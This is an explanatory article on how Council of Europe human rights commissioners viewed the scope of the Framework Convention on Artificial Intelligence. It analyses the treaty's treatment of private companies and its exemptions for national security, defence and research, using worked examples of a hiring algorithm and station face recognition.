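# The Council of Europe Commissioners for Human Rights on the scope of the AI Framework Convention

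## The Commissioners, the treaty and the recommendations of 2019 and 2023

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a Council of Europe treaty in which states undertake to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its scope, meaning the activities and actors its duties apply to, has drawn heavy argument on two points: how far the duties apply to private companies, and whether they apply to the AI that states use for national security.

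Two successive Council of Europe Commissioners for Human Rights have spoken about what rules on AI should cover. Dunja Mijatović, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, held the office from April 2018 to March 2024, while states were negotiating the treaty. Michael O'Flaherty, from Ireland, took over on 1 April 2024, after negotiators had settled the text.

### The Council of Europe and its Commissioner

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is older than the European Union and separate from it. The EU has 27 members and passes laws that apply directly in all of them, such as its AI Act of 2024. The Council of Europe cannot do this. It drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopts the treaties. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives opinions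 on draft treaties and elects the Commissioner.

The Commissioner's powers come from Resolution (99) 50 of the Council of Europe (1999), which describes the office as a "non-judicial institution". The Commissioner promotes awareness of human rights, advises governments, identifies shortcomings in their law and practice, and may issue recommendations, opinions and reports. The Commissioner serves a single six-year term, which removes one reason to please the governments that draw up the list of candidates. The Commissioner may not take up individual complaints and must not do the work of the European Court of Human Rights.

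States must make the Commissioner's work possible and supply information on request. The resolution does not oblige them to follow the Commissioner's advice, and the Commissioner can help correct a shortcoming only if the state agrees. So when a Commissioner says that an AI treaty "should" cover something, the statement is advice to governments. It can persuade them if the legal argument behind it is good, but no state breaks the law merely by ignoring it.

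### From the first draft to Vilnius

Between 2019 and 2021, an ad hoc committee (CAHAI) studied whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers approved a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to negotiate the text. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists ten plenary meetings, from April 2022 to March 2024. On the day of the first meeting, ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* included a warning from civil society organisations that CAHAI's recommendations did not go far enough in protecting human rights.

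The negotiation always included non-European states. Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, listed the participants as the 46 member states, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, the United States and Israel, with the European Union taking part in its own right. The Commissioner's office could also send representatives to the CAI, without voting rights.

The CAI published successive drafts in February, July and December 2023 and finished its third and last reading at its tenth plenary, on 11–14 March 2024. According to the official meeting report, *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the chair opened the session by saying that the text was almost final. The committee then approved the draft and sent it to the Committee of Ministers. At the end, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) made a statement expressing concern about the draft's contents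 and the way the committee had examined them, but the committee took note of the statement and went ahead.

The remaining steps were largely formal. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported that the Assembly approved the draft unanimously in April but regretted how differently the draft treats public bodies and companies. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

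The Commissioner changed between the end of negotiations and the treaty's adoption. Leblanc reports in *Irishman Michael O’Flaherty to be Council of Europe’s new Commissioner* that the Assembly elected O'Flaherty in January 2024 with 104 votes, against 70 and 37 for the other two candidates. But Mijatović's term ran until 31 March, and O'Flaherty started 18 days after the last negotiating session. He therefore had no part, as Commissioner, in the debate over what the CAI should write, but he could comment on the text before ministers adopted it and on how states should apply it afterwards.

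### The legal vocabulary

Both Commissioners work from the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the 1950 treaty that binds all 46 members. A person who believes a state has violated the ECHR can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights after the national courts have failed to remedy it. For example, someone whose photograph the police keep in a face recognition database could rely on Article 8, which protects private life. The United States and Canada negotiated the AI treaty but are not bound by the ECHR, so the AI treaty could matter more for them than for the Europeans.

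The ECHR obliges states not to violate rights and, in many situations, to act to prevent others from violating them. Lawyers call this second duty a positive obligation. One way to meet it is a law that lets a tribunal fine a bank for discriminating through an automated lending system. Finland had such a law, and its tribunal used it to fine a bank for this.

Most rights in the ECHR allow for restrictions. A state that restricts one has to show three things:

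- **Legality:** the measure has a basis in law that is clear enough to limit what officials may do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the legal basis for police use of automated facial recognition insufficient, because it left too much to the discretion of individual officers.
- **Necessity:** the measure answers a real need that a milder one would not meet. Filming a whole town to catch one vandal fails if a single camera would do.
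- **Proportionality:** the harm to the right is not out of balance with what the state gains. Also in 2020, the District Court of The Hague overturned a law that let the Dutch government use a risk model to find suspected welfare fraud, a legitimate aim, because of what the scheme did to privacy.

Mijatović cites all three of these cases in the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), the second of her two recommendations on AI. She argues that the test already exists, that lawyers across Europe know how to apply it, and that it works for AI as it does for anything else. Many governments had instead written ethical principles for AI. She objects that these are vague and weaken legal accountability, since a state can fall short of an ethical principle without breaking any obligation.

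### The recommendations of 2019 and 2023

Mijatović published the first recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), on 14 May 2019, three years before the CAI first met. It addresses national authorities and sets out ten areas for action. Seven concern what states should do: assess the human rights impact of AI systems, consult the public, apply human rights standards in the private sector, inform people that a system is in use, set up independent oversight, provide remedies, and promote knowledge of AI. The other three cover rights that need particular attention: equality and non-discrimination; data protection and privacy; and, as a single area, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, and the right to work. A checklist at the end lists what to do and what to avoid in each area.

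Much of the rest depends on impact assessment, which a public authority should carry out before it acquires, develops or deploys an AI system. The authority must first consider a wide range of rights that the system could affect. A content moderation algorithm most obviously affects freedom of expression, but a wrongful takedown can also feed into software that screens job applicants. The authority then looks for ways to reduce the risks and assesses whether those that remain are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. It should consult the public during the assessment and publish the result.

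If the assessment reveals a real risk of a human rights violation in a system already in use, the authority should suspend the system immediately until safeguards are in place. If no safeguard can meaningfully reduce the risk, the authority should not use the system. This is much stricter than a duty to write a report but, like all of a Commissioner's recommendations, it is not binding.

Four years later Mijatović reviewed what states had done. On 30 and 31 March 2023, according to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*, she met representatives of national equality bodies and human rights institutions in Amsterdam. Thirty heads and senior representatives took part, and their remarks appear, without names, throughout the follow-up recommendation. One argued that in a dispute over algorithmic discrimination, the user of the algorithm should bear the burden of proof, not the person complaining.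 Mijatović similarly recommended that new AI laws keep the reversed burden of proof that already exists for discrimination complaints.

The follow-up came out on 9 May 2023, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *The Commissioner for Human Rights publishes report "Human rights by design"*. Mijatović found some progress. The Netherlands had become the first member state to require human rights impact assessments from public institutions that use algorithms to make decisions about people, and Helsinki and Amsterdam had opened public registers of the AI they use. But she judged the overall response inconsistent and slow, and identified three obstacles.

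The first was the lack of a comprehensive approach. States regulated sector by sector, looked at only a few rights, above all data protection, and left oversight to data protection authorities. These authorities can impose fines, but they rarely have the mandate or expertise to deal with other rights. Data protection law is also of little use where a system does harm without processing personal data. Mijatović wanted assessments before and after deployment, and fully independent supervisors who could investigate public authorities and companies.

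A second obstacle was trade secrecy, which kept information from the public and even from courts. A court in Bologna, ruling on the algorithm that governed delivery riders' access to work, complained that the company had not disclosed how it calculated riders' statistics. The Commissioner recommended that courts and regulators have the power to compel disclosure, and that public authorities not buy a system if the supplier withholds information needed for a proper impact assessment.

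The third obstacle was that governments had been reactive. They had left the direction of AI development to companies and were missing chances to use the technology for human rights, for instance to expose existing prejudice or find the people most in need of help. This obstacle is the least legal of the three, and the recommendations on it mostly concern research funding and cooperation. They also include giving courts and regulators the power to impose a moratorium on a system, or to order the destruction of one built on unlawfully processed data.

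The CAI was in the middle of its work when this appeared, and Mijatović thought some states might be using that as a reason to wait. She rejected this excuse, writing that negotiations at regional level "do not diminish the standing obligations of member states" to protect people against abuses by third parties, including AI companies. If she is right, and it is hard to see how she could be wrong about states bound by the ECHR, a gap in the new treaty's scope removes the additional, AI-specific duty but does not by itself release a European state from a duty it already has.

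### The statement of 13 March 2024

Mijatović's most direct intervention on the treaty is a short statement that the Council of Europe published on her website as the negotiations reached what she called "their final stage". The Council of Europe's *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2024* (2024) dates it to 13 March 2024, the third day of the CAI's four-day final session. That was very late to ask for substantive changes, but she wrote that she was reiterating her position, so at least part of the statement was not new.

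Her office seems to have done little else in public on the treaty during the last months. In January 2024 she called in general terms for "robust legal frameworks" on AI, in the foreword to the Council of Europe's *Annual Activity Report 2023* (2024). The Council of Europe's *4th Quarterly Activity Report 2023* (2024) has only one AI entry for October to December 2023, a virtual workshop at Stanford University. The 13 March statement is the only AI entry for January to March 2024. The report of the final CAI session mentions ENNHRI's protest but records no intervention by the Commissioner or her staff.

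The statement contains four demands:

1. The treaty should include a positive obligation for states to create a legal framework that protects people from all human rights violations, whether public or private actors commit them.
2. Any exemption from its scope should be based on law, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.
3. It should set clear criteria, common to all the states that join, for deciding which risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are unacceptable, and for banning them.
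4. It should explicitly safeguard the right to an effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions.

The first two concern scope. Others shared Mijatović's concern about bans. Two days earlier, the EU's data protection supervisor had also criticised the draft, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the lack of clear prohibitions as a concern. The final text has no common criteria, and Article 16 obliges each state to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

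She based the fourth demand on Article 13 of the ECHR, which guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. That article dates from 1950 and does not mention automated decisions. Articles 14 and 15 of the Framework Convention require accessible and effective remedies to the extent that a state's international obligations already call for them. They also require procedural safeguards for the people affected, but do not expressly grant a right to human review.

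## Whether the treaty should bind private companies

Mijatović's first demand in March 2024 concerned private companies. Treaties bind only states, so no version of this one could have imposed duties on companies directly. The negotiators were arguing about whether states must hold companies to the same AI standards as their own authorities or may take a looser approach to them.

### Mijatović's position from 2019 to 2024

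In her 2019 recommendation, Mijatović asked for the same standards for public and private AI when a company's system was intended for a public body or public service. For companies in general, she asked states to take their own measures and set up independent oversight of everyone who develops or uses AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Council of Europe publish recommendations for the regulation of AI* quotes her as expecting all developers and users of AI to "know and show" their compliance with human rights principles. The phrase comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text from 2011, and means that a company should be able to show that it has looked for harm and dealt with it.

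By 2023 Mijatović was less willing to rely on companies' cooperation. In the follow-up recommendation from the Council of Europe, she objected that most impact assessment schemes were voluntary for companies, when they should have been binding obligations of states. She also found that governments relied "almost exclusively" on data protection law to deal with abuses by AI companies. Of the 46 member states, 21 had a national plan for carrying out the Guiding Principles, but few of the plans mentioned AI. Luxembourg's did, but it still appeared to fall back on data protection law. Companies had meanwhile started asking for regulation. Mijatović was suspicious because their appeals downplayed human rights and seemed to be partly an attempt to shape the rules.

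The Council of Europe statement of March 2024 demanded this of the treaty. Read literally, "a legal and regulatory framework" against violations "by public or private sector actors" does not require identical duties for the two sectors. A state could have one law for authorities and another for employers, as long as both protected people effectively. But a voluntary code of conduct for companies would not be enough.

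### The argument for covering companies

The argument for binding private companies is that they build and run most AI, and that states already have a duty under the ECHR to protect people against third parties, including companies. A treaty that covered only public authorities would therefore require less of states than the ECHR already does.

Mijatović gives no figures for the claim about companies, though few people would dispute it. But the treaty's scope depends on who uses a system on people, and even a narrow treaty, if it covered contractors, would apply to a company that builds fraud detection software for a ministry. The claim matters more where no public body is involved, as when a bank decides on loans or a platform allocates work. Among her examples are two court orders, from Amsterdam and London, that a ride-hailing company reinstate and compensate drivers its algorithm had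 dismissed.

The claim about existing duties is sound for the 46 member states, but those duties have limits. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that harm alone never puts a state in breach. Breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. In addition, Article 14 of the ECHR prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the rights the ECHR protects, which do not include a right to a job.

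The conclusion is the weakest part of Mijatović's argument. Article 21 confirms that a gap in the treaty leaves existing duties in place, so a treaty for public authorities alone would have left states' duties regarding companies as general as they were before. Her conclusion needs the further premise that these duties are too general to guide states on AI. CAHAI's 2020 feasibility study supports that premise, since it listed the lack of concrete obligations among four legal gaps that a treaty could fill. With that premise, the argument works, but it supports spelling out what states must do about companies, which need not mean copying the rules for public authorities.

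The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities and their contractors would contradict the negotiators' mandate, because the Committee of Ministers had asked for a "transversal" treaty, one that cuts across sectors. Ævarsdóttir (2024) quotes the EDPS statement of 11 March 2024 in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*, her report to the Parliamentary Assembly as its rapporteur on the treaty. The EDPS also feared that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty in different ways. The final text does extend to other companies, which partly answers the objection about the mandate, but it strengthens the concern about uneven application because each state can choose how to treat those companies.

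### What Article 3(1) requires

The treaty separates companies that work for the state from all others (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(1)(a), each state must apply the whole treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". This clause extends to contractors, private providers of public services and public procurement, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which helps in understanding the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation. A firm that scores benefit claims for a city is therefore fully covered. Stoyanova expects disagreement about what acting on the state's behalf means, and a private hospital that treats some patients at public expense could be a hard case.

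For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each state to "address risks and impacts" arising from their AI, in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the state must declare how it will do this. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substance, from the ban on discrimination to risk management and oversight. The state may amend its declaration at any time, and the article does not prohibit it from switching from applying the chapters in full to taking other measures.

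According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, states that must "address" the risks cannot merely acknowledge them and have to adopt or maintain actual measures. But the report adds that states need not pass new legislation and may use "voluntary measures". Here the treaty falls short of the legal and regulatory framework Mijatović wanted. Only a year before asking for it, she had complained about assessments that companies could choose not to do.

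Stoyanova is more favourable, reading Article 3(1)(b) as a positive obligation to regulate companies, much like the one in the ECHR. She finds the two options hard to tell apart. If she is right, Mijatović got the obligation she wanted, but no guarantee that states will fulfil it through law.

### A hiring algorithm under each option

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants and marks them down for gaps in their employment, which puts women who have taken time off to raise children at a disadvantage. Article 3(1)(a) would apply if a recruitment firm used the software on behalf of a ministry, but it does not apply here because the chain is hiring for itself. The risk is familiar, as the explanatory report mentions staff recruitment and the Parliamentary Assembly said in 2020 that governments should always treat AI for recruitment as "high risk".

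In a state that applies Chapters II to VI to companies, Article 10 requires measures to ensure that the ranking respects equality and the prohibition of discrimination. Article 16 requires measures to identify and reduce risks, including documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A test that compared the scores of men and women with similar skills could reveal the problem before anyone lost a job because of it. If nobody caught it, Article 14 would require the state to ensure that relevant information about the system is documented and, where appropriate, reaches the applicant in enough detail for her to contest the decision. She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 26, an independent body with adequate powers oversees compliance.

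Even here, she cannot sue the supermarket under the treaty. She has to rely on national law. That law may well be a decades-old discrimination act, because the treaty lets states "adopt or maintain" measures.

In a state that has chosen other measures, the government might publish guidance for employers and support a voluntary certification scheme for recruitment software. A supermarket could ignore both without breaking any rule, and might never test the software. The applicant would keep her rights under ordinary discrimination law, but she might never learn that software had ranked her, and would then have little reason to suspect discrimination. The state would have to report on its measures within two years of joining the treaty, and the other parties could recommend that it do more but not order it to. The applicant's disadvantage compared with one in the other state would depend mostly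 on the national law both countries already had, and might be small if that law was strong.

### How the wording changed

Companies were fully inside the treaty when the negotiations began. Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts and Ævarsdóttir's account of the last months show how that changed:

| Draft | Treatment of companies |
| --- | --- |
| June 2022 and February 2023 | The treaty applies to public and private actors alike |
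| July 2023 | The explicit coverage of private actors disappears |
| December 2023 | Option A keeps companies in scope; options B and C set a lighter duty for them |
| March 2024, before the final session | New options allow states to opt out of covering companies |
| Final text | Each state declares how it will address companies |

Stoyanova concludes that the concrete level of protection fell during the negotiations, and the treatment of companies was only part of this. The early drafts also gave the "AI subject", the person affected by a system, rights to relevant records, to human review, and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. In the July 2023 draft, these were no longer rights. This may matter as much to the supermarket applicant as the change in scope, because even if the treaty applies in full, she can now rely only on the state's duties instead of these rights.

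It is harder to establish which states wanted companies treated differently, because the drafting sessions were closed to observers and states' positions remain confidential. Stoyanova mentions reports that the involvement of states such as the United States weakened the safeguards, but cautions that any single state's influence is difficult to document. Ævarsdóttir writes only that some states were not ready to accept equal coverage, and implies that they were a minority.

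Campaigners were more direct in a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. They argued that if the State Department feared a conflict with US law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask "every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The letter is good evidence of what campaigners believed the United States was requesting, but weaker evidence of its actual requests.

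The drafting group produced the final wording at the very end. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions, complains that the plenary had no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

### The case for the compromise

The best argument for Article 3(1)(b) is that it may bring in more states. CAHAI had recommended a treaty with global reach, and in its feasibility study it expected states to be more willing to join a general framework than a detailed convention. It also thought that detailed rules might be premature and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so a loose duty could protect more people than a strict one if the United States would accept only the loose one.

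There were other ways to keep the United States in the treaty. Ævarsdóttir preferred full coverage, but would have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions, with each state covering companies fully unless it declared otherwise. The final text does not make full coverage the default. The United States signed in September 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige it to carry out the treaty. If it never ratifies, the other states will have gained very little by weakening the text.

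The rest of the treaty already lets states choose how they regulate business. The explanatory report allows them to implement Chapters II to VI through existing laws, guidance or industry agreements, including measures that are not legally binding. Defenders of the option of "other appropriate measures" can also rightly point out that countries regulate business differently and need this freedom, but states have it without the option. The option adds freedom from the specific standards in those chapters.

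A third defence is that states already have these duties, and Article 3(1)(b) expressly forbids them to use that provision to limit their international human rights obligations. The best reply is Mijatović's 2023 review, which found that states had been slow to act on these duties. She cites the privacy organisation noyb, which had waited more than three years for final decisions on complaints against large online platforms. The defence is also weaker for people in countries that are not parties to the ECHR.

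The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee sided with the critics. In its draft opinion to the Assembly in April 2024, it called the differentiated approach "a significant loophole" and considered it inconsistent with the earlier positions of the Assembly, CAHAI and the Commissioner. The comparison with Mijatović's position is fair insofar as the treaty allows voluntary measures, but her 2024 statement did not insist on identical duties for companies and public authorities. The committee urged all Council of Europe members to choose full application when they ratify, and wanted the parties to review one another's treatment of companies. It proposed eleven amendments to the treaty but none to Article 3(1), because Ævarsdóttir thought reopening the compromise was unrealistic. She expected every member state that ratified to choose full application.

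### The declarations so far

Norway did what she hoped, declaring on signing in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine, also a Council of Europe member, declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. The explanatory report says declarations are required for legal certainty and transparency. Ukraine's declaration provides little of either, since Ukrainian companies cannot tell from it what they will have to do.

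The EU's declaration matters most because it covers 27 countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) provided for the EU to join the treaty without its member states and to implement it through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that market or use AI systems in the EU.

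The declaration formally applies the treaty to private companies in full, but what it requires of them depends on the AI Act. Many of the Act's obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, and recruitment is one of the areas it lists. As Stoyanova explains, a system in a listed area can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks applicants is unlikely to qualify for this exception, but software that only converts CVs to a common format might. The declaration therefore adds little to what companies in the EU must already do. It constrains the EU itself more, because legislators who weaken the AI Act will have to consider whether the result still satisfies Chapters II to VI.

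In June 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 signatories, and only these three had made a declaration. The other 17, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, may wait until they ratify to make one.

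## Exemptions for national security, defence and research

Mijatović's second demand, in the Council of Europe statement of March 2024, was that any exemptions from the treaty's scope should be "based on law and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". She did not ask for a treaty without exemptions, and she did not name national security, defence or research. She left the negotiators to work out which exemptions could meet her condition.

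When a state restricts a right, courts test whether the restriction is justified. If the police tap a suspect's phone, for example, the suspect's right to private life still applies, and the state loses the case if it cannot justify that particular tap. An exemption from scope removes this duty in advance. If a privacy statute exempts the intelligence service, the service never has to justify a tap under that statute, however excessive.

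It is not obvious how an exemption could be necessary and proportionate. Mijatović may have meant that the negotiators had to justify the clause itself by showing why a whole class of activity could not comply with the treaty's duties. Or she may have meant that every activity a state exempts must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The treaty comes much closer to meeting her condition on the second reading.

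### Secrecy, policing and spyware in her earlier texts

In her 2019 recommendation, Mijatović wrote that states should not use secrecy to block an impact assessment, and she asked for the strictest scrutiny of AI in policing. A treaty could exempt some activities and still respect both points, but it could hardly do so if it exempted all security work from impact assessments.

In her 2023 follow-up recommendation, she went further and wrote that laws on AI should cover every system that has "the potential to interfere with human rights", whatever sector it is meant for. She was objecting to states that regulated one sector at a time, so this probably should not be read as rejecting a security exemption, although taken literally it leaves no room for one. The uses of AI she lists include policing, criminal justice and border control, but not intelligence or the armed forces.

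Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, dealt with national security directly in *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*, a comment of 27 January 2023 on Pegasus. Pegasus gives its user access to everything on a phone, including the microphone and camera, without the owner having to click on anything. Journalists had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets, many of them belonging to journalists, opposition leaders and human rights defenders.

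Mijatović accepted that states may need sophisticated surveillance technology to protect national security, but she still applied the usual test to its use. She doubted that any law could authorise Pegasus precisely enough, because it also exposes everyone around the target. She found that in most cases governments had used national security as a "pretext" for spying on critics. Even where the threat was real, she found it difficult to imagine such an intrusion being proportionate. She called for a strict moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of such tools.

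The comment does not mention AI or the treaty. But in the follow-up recommendation, less than four months later, she gave the continued use of spyware as an example of how slowly states were responding to the risks of AI. She would probably have wanted the same test for an intelligence service's AI, though she never said so about the treaty.

### What civil society asked for

Eight days before Mijatović's statement, about a hundred organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). They included Reporters Without Borders and EUROMIL, a European federation of military associations and trade unions. The signatories urged negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". Mijatović used neither the phrase "blanket exemptions" nor the word "defence".

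The letter is more specific than her statement, but the two are more similar than they seem. The signatories objected to an "unconditional waiving" of safeguards, so an exemption with serious conditions might have satisfied them.

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, signed the letter, but its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* went further. It proposed that the treaty either omit national security or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights. A state would then have to justify each restriction as lawful, necessary and proportionate. Neither option exempts national security from the treaty's scope, whereas Mijatović would have accepted an exemption that met her condition.

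CINGO's position avoids the puzzle in Mijatović's sentence because it uses the test for the purpose courts developed it for. It relies on *Handyside v. United Kingdom*, a 1976 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, to argue that national authorities have some discretion in weighing rights against security but no blanket exceptions. CINGO's approach would have been awkward to add to the final treaty, however, because the negotiators had by then turned most of the individual rights in the early drafts into duties of states, which left few rights for a state to restrict.

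### The treaty's three clauses

The exemption for defence is the shortest and has no conditions. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that other international law may still cover military AI.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. The exemption ends if developers test the system, or do something similar, in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university that tries out face recognition on volunteers in a laboratory would normally be exempt, but not if it tried the same system on passengers in a station.

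This clause is the easiest to reconcile with Mijatović's condition, because the exemption ends where testing puts rights at risk. But it still leaves a gap, because AI can harm people's rights at any stage, as she pointed out in 2023, including when developers collect data and build the model. Copying millions of photographs from the internet to train a system is not obviously "testing or similar activities". According to the explanatory report, a system that becomes available must in principle comply with the treaty in its design and development too. The treaty would then cover the copying, but it might never do so if the developer didn't release the system.

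Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions and processes. A state can still choose to apply the treaty to them. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can extend to a private contractor.

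The negotiators had considered narrower versions. The Council of Europe draft of December 2023 contained several competing proposals, which differ from the final clause in small words with large effects:

| Version | What a state may do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | Not apply the treaty | To protect "essential" security interests, "if" the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
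| Option B | Take measures that it "determines are necessary" | To protect security interests, consistently with international law |
| Option C | Restrict particular provisions | If the activity is "necessary" to protect "essential" interests and respects international law |
| Final text | Not apply the treaty | For activities "related to" protecting security interests, "with the understanding that" they respect international law and democratic institutions |

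Option C was closest to what Mijatović asked for three months later. It would have required a state to show a need, and allowed it to restrict some provisions while leaving others in place. Option B was worse than the adopted text in one respect, since it let each state judge for itself what was necessary. But the adopted text dropped the words "essential" and "necessary", and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that".

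The last change made the limit on the exemption less clear. With "if", the treaty would have applied to a security operation that violated human rights. With an "understanding", a state that commits such a violation may not lose the exemption. Marc Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting and had signed the open letter, reads the final wording as binding. He writes in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) that states will be obliged to ensure that their security activities respect international law. The explanatory report supports this reading, but the obligation it describes comes from other treaties and would exist without Article 3(2).

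### The national security clause against Mijatović's condition

Mijatović wanted exemptions to have a basis in law. Article 3(2) provides only a very loose one. The treaty does not define national security, and a state does not have to pass legislation specifying which activities it exempts. It does not have to declare or report them either, because those duties cover only Article 3(1). The other parties might therefore never find out how much AI a government has exempted.

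The clause fails the test of necessity because an activity only has to relate to national security, and the state does not have to show that applying the treaty would do any harm. Some duties clearly could do harm. For example, telling a suspected spy that software has picked him out would ruin the investigation. But the state can use the same ground to drop its duty to test the software for errors before using it, even though testing would not ruin the investigation.

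The national security exemption is also hard to defend as proportionate, because it removes every duty in the treaty at once. Under the explanatory report, however, it applies "only if and insofar as" an activity relates to national security, so the treaty still covers a system's other uses. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

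The reference to democratic institutions and processes is the closest equivalent of "in a democratic society", but it does not require the weighing that courts associate with that phrase.

The result is much better if Mijatović was thinking of the exempted activities. According to the explanatory report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the rights and, where a state's existing obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. This is almost exactly her wording, but the report is not binding, and the passage only restates duties that states have under other treaties.

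### One face recognition system, two users

Suppose a city installs face recognition cameras in its railway station. The software compares every passing face with a watch list and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The police use the system to look for people wanted for robbery. The national intelligence service uses the same system, with its own list, to look for people it suspects of spying for another country.

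The whole treaty applies to the police, including the duties on risks, equality and remedies that could have helped the supermarket's job applicant. Testing under Article 16 could show that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, which would also matter under Article 10 on equality. Article 11 requires safeguards for the personal data of everyone who walks past. If the software mistakes a commuter for a robber, she must have an effective way to complain. The state must also consider whether this use of AI needs a ban.

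The ECHR applies to the police as well. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to identify and arrest him. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales criticised the vague legal basis for police face recognition. According to the follow-up recommendation, it also criticised the police for failing to assess properly the system's implications for data protection and equality. The treaty would make such assessments part of the state's duties from the start.

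The intelligence service need not fulfil any of the treaty's duties, such as testing the software, documenting its risks or setting up a complaints procedure. The ECHR still applies and sets strict requirements for secret surveillance. According to Mijatović's summary of the case law in her Council of Europe comment on spyware, the law must specify whom the service may watch and for what, limit how long it may do so, and regulate the storage and destruction of the data. The supervisors must be independent and answer to parliament, not the government. The service may use secret devices only against an aggravated threat, after traditional methods have proved inefficient in the specific case. A system that scans every passenger in a station would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

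If the police stop the commuter because of the false match, she at least knows that something has happened. If the intelligence service followed her for weeks because of the same match, she would probably never learn of it. She would still have a right to a remedy under the ECHR, but she could not use it without knowing she had been followed. If the treaty's duties had applied to the service, someone might have found the fault before the software was used.

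It can also be unclear which set of duties applies. If the police use the intelligence service's list to look for a suspected terrorist, they are investigating a crime and may also be protecting national security. The state, which has an interest in the outcome, will usually decide which duties apply.

### The case for the exemptions

The defence exemption has the firmest basis. Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949, excludes matters of national defence from the organisation's scope, and the negotiators copied its wording. A committee of the Council of Europe could hardly have ignored this, and the open letter contains no counterargument. But the Statute refers only to defence, so it does not support the exemption for national security.

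Governments could justify the national security exemption by citing EU law. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had good reason not to accept duties regarding intelligence services. This does not explain why the other parties needed an exemption, since the treaty could have imposed the duties on states and let the EU join within the limits of its powers. That might have achieved less than critics expect, however, because the EU joined without its member states, and their intelligence services would have remained outside the treaty unless those states ratified it themselves.

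The argument that the ECHR applies anyway matters most, because if it is right, the exemptions do little harm. Article 21 protects existing rights, and the exemptions give no European intelligence service permission to violate them. CINGO replied that non-European states could join the treaty without being bound by the ECHR. That is correct, but those states are still bound by other human rights law. The United States, Canada and Japan are all parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN's main treaty on such rights. However, people there have no court like the one in Strasbourg that can give binding judgments on their complaints.

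A better reply, which also holds for Europeans, is that the ECHR is mostly used after something has gone wrong and a victim has found out, while the treaty's duties to assess, document and test apply beforehand. The treaty also lets states adapt their measures to the context and requires them to inform the people affected only "where appropriate", so a government could have kept its operations secret without an exemption from the whole treaty.

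Critics also fear that governments will apply the national security label too widely. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed court decisions on national security and concluded in *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* that states easily stretch the definition and use it to avoid scrutiny of AI, particularly in surveillance and counter-terrorism. SecurityWeek warned that in times of high tension a state can present almost anything as relevant to national security.

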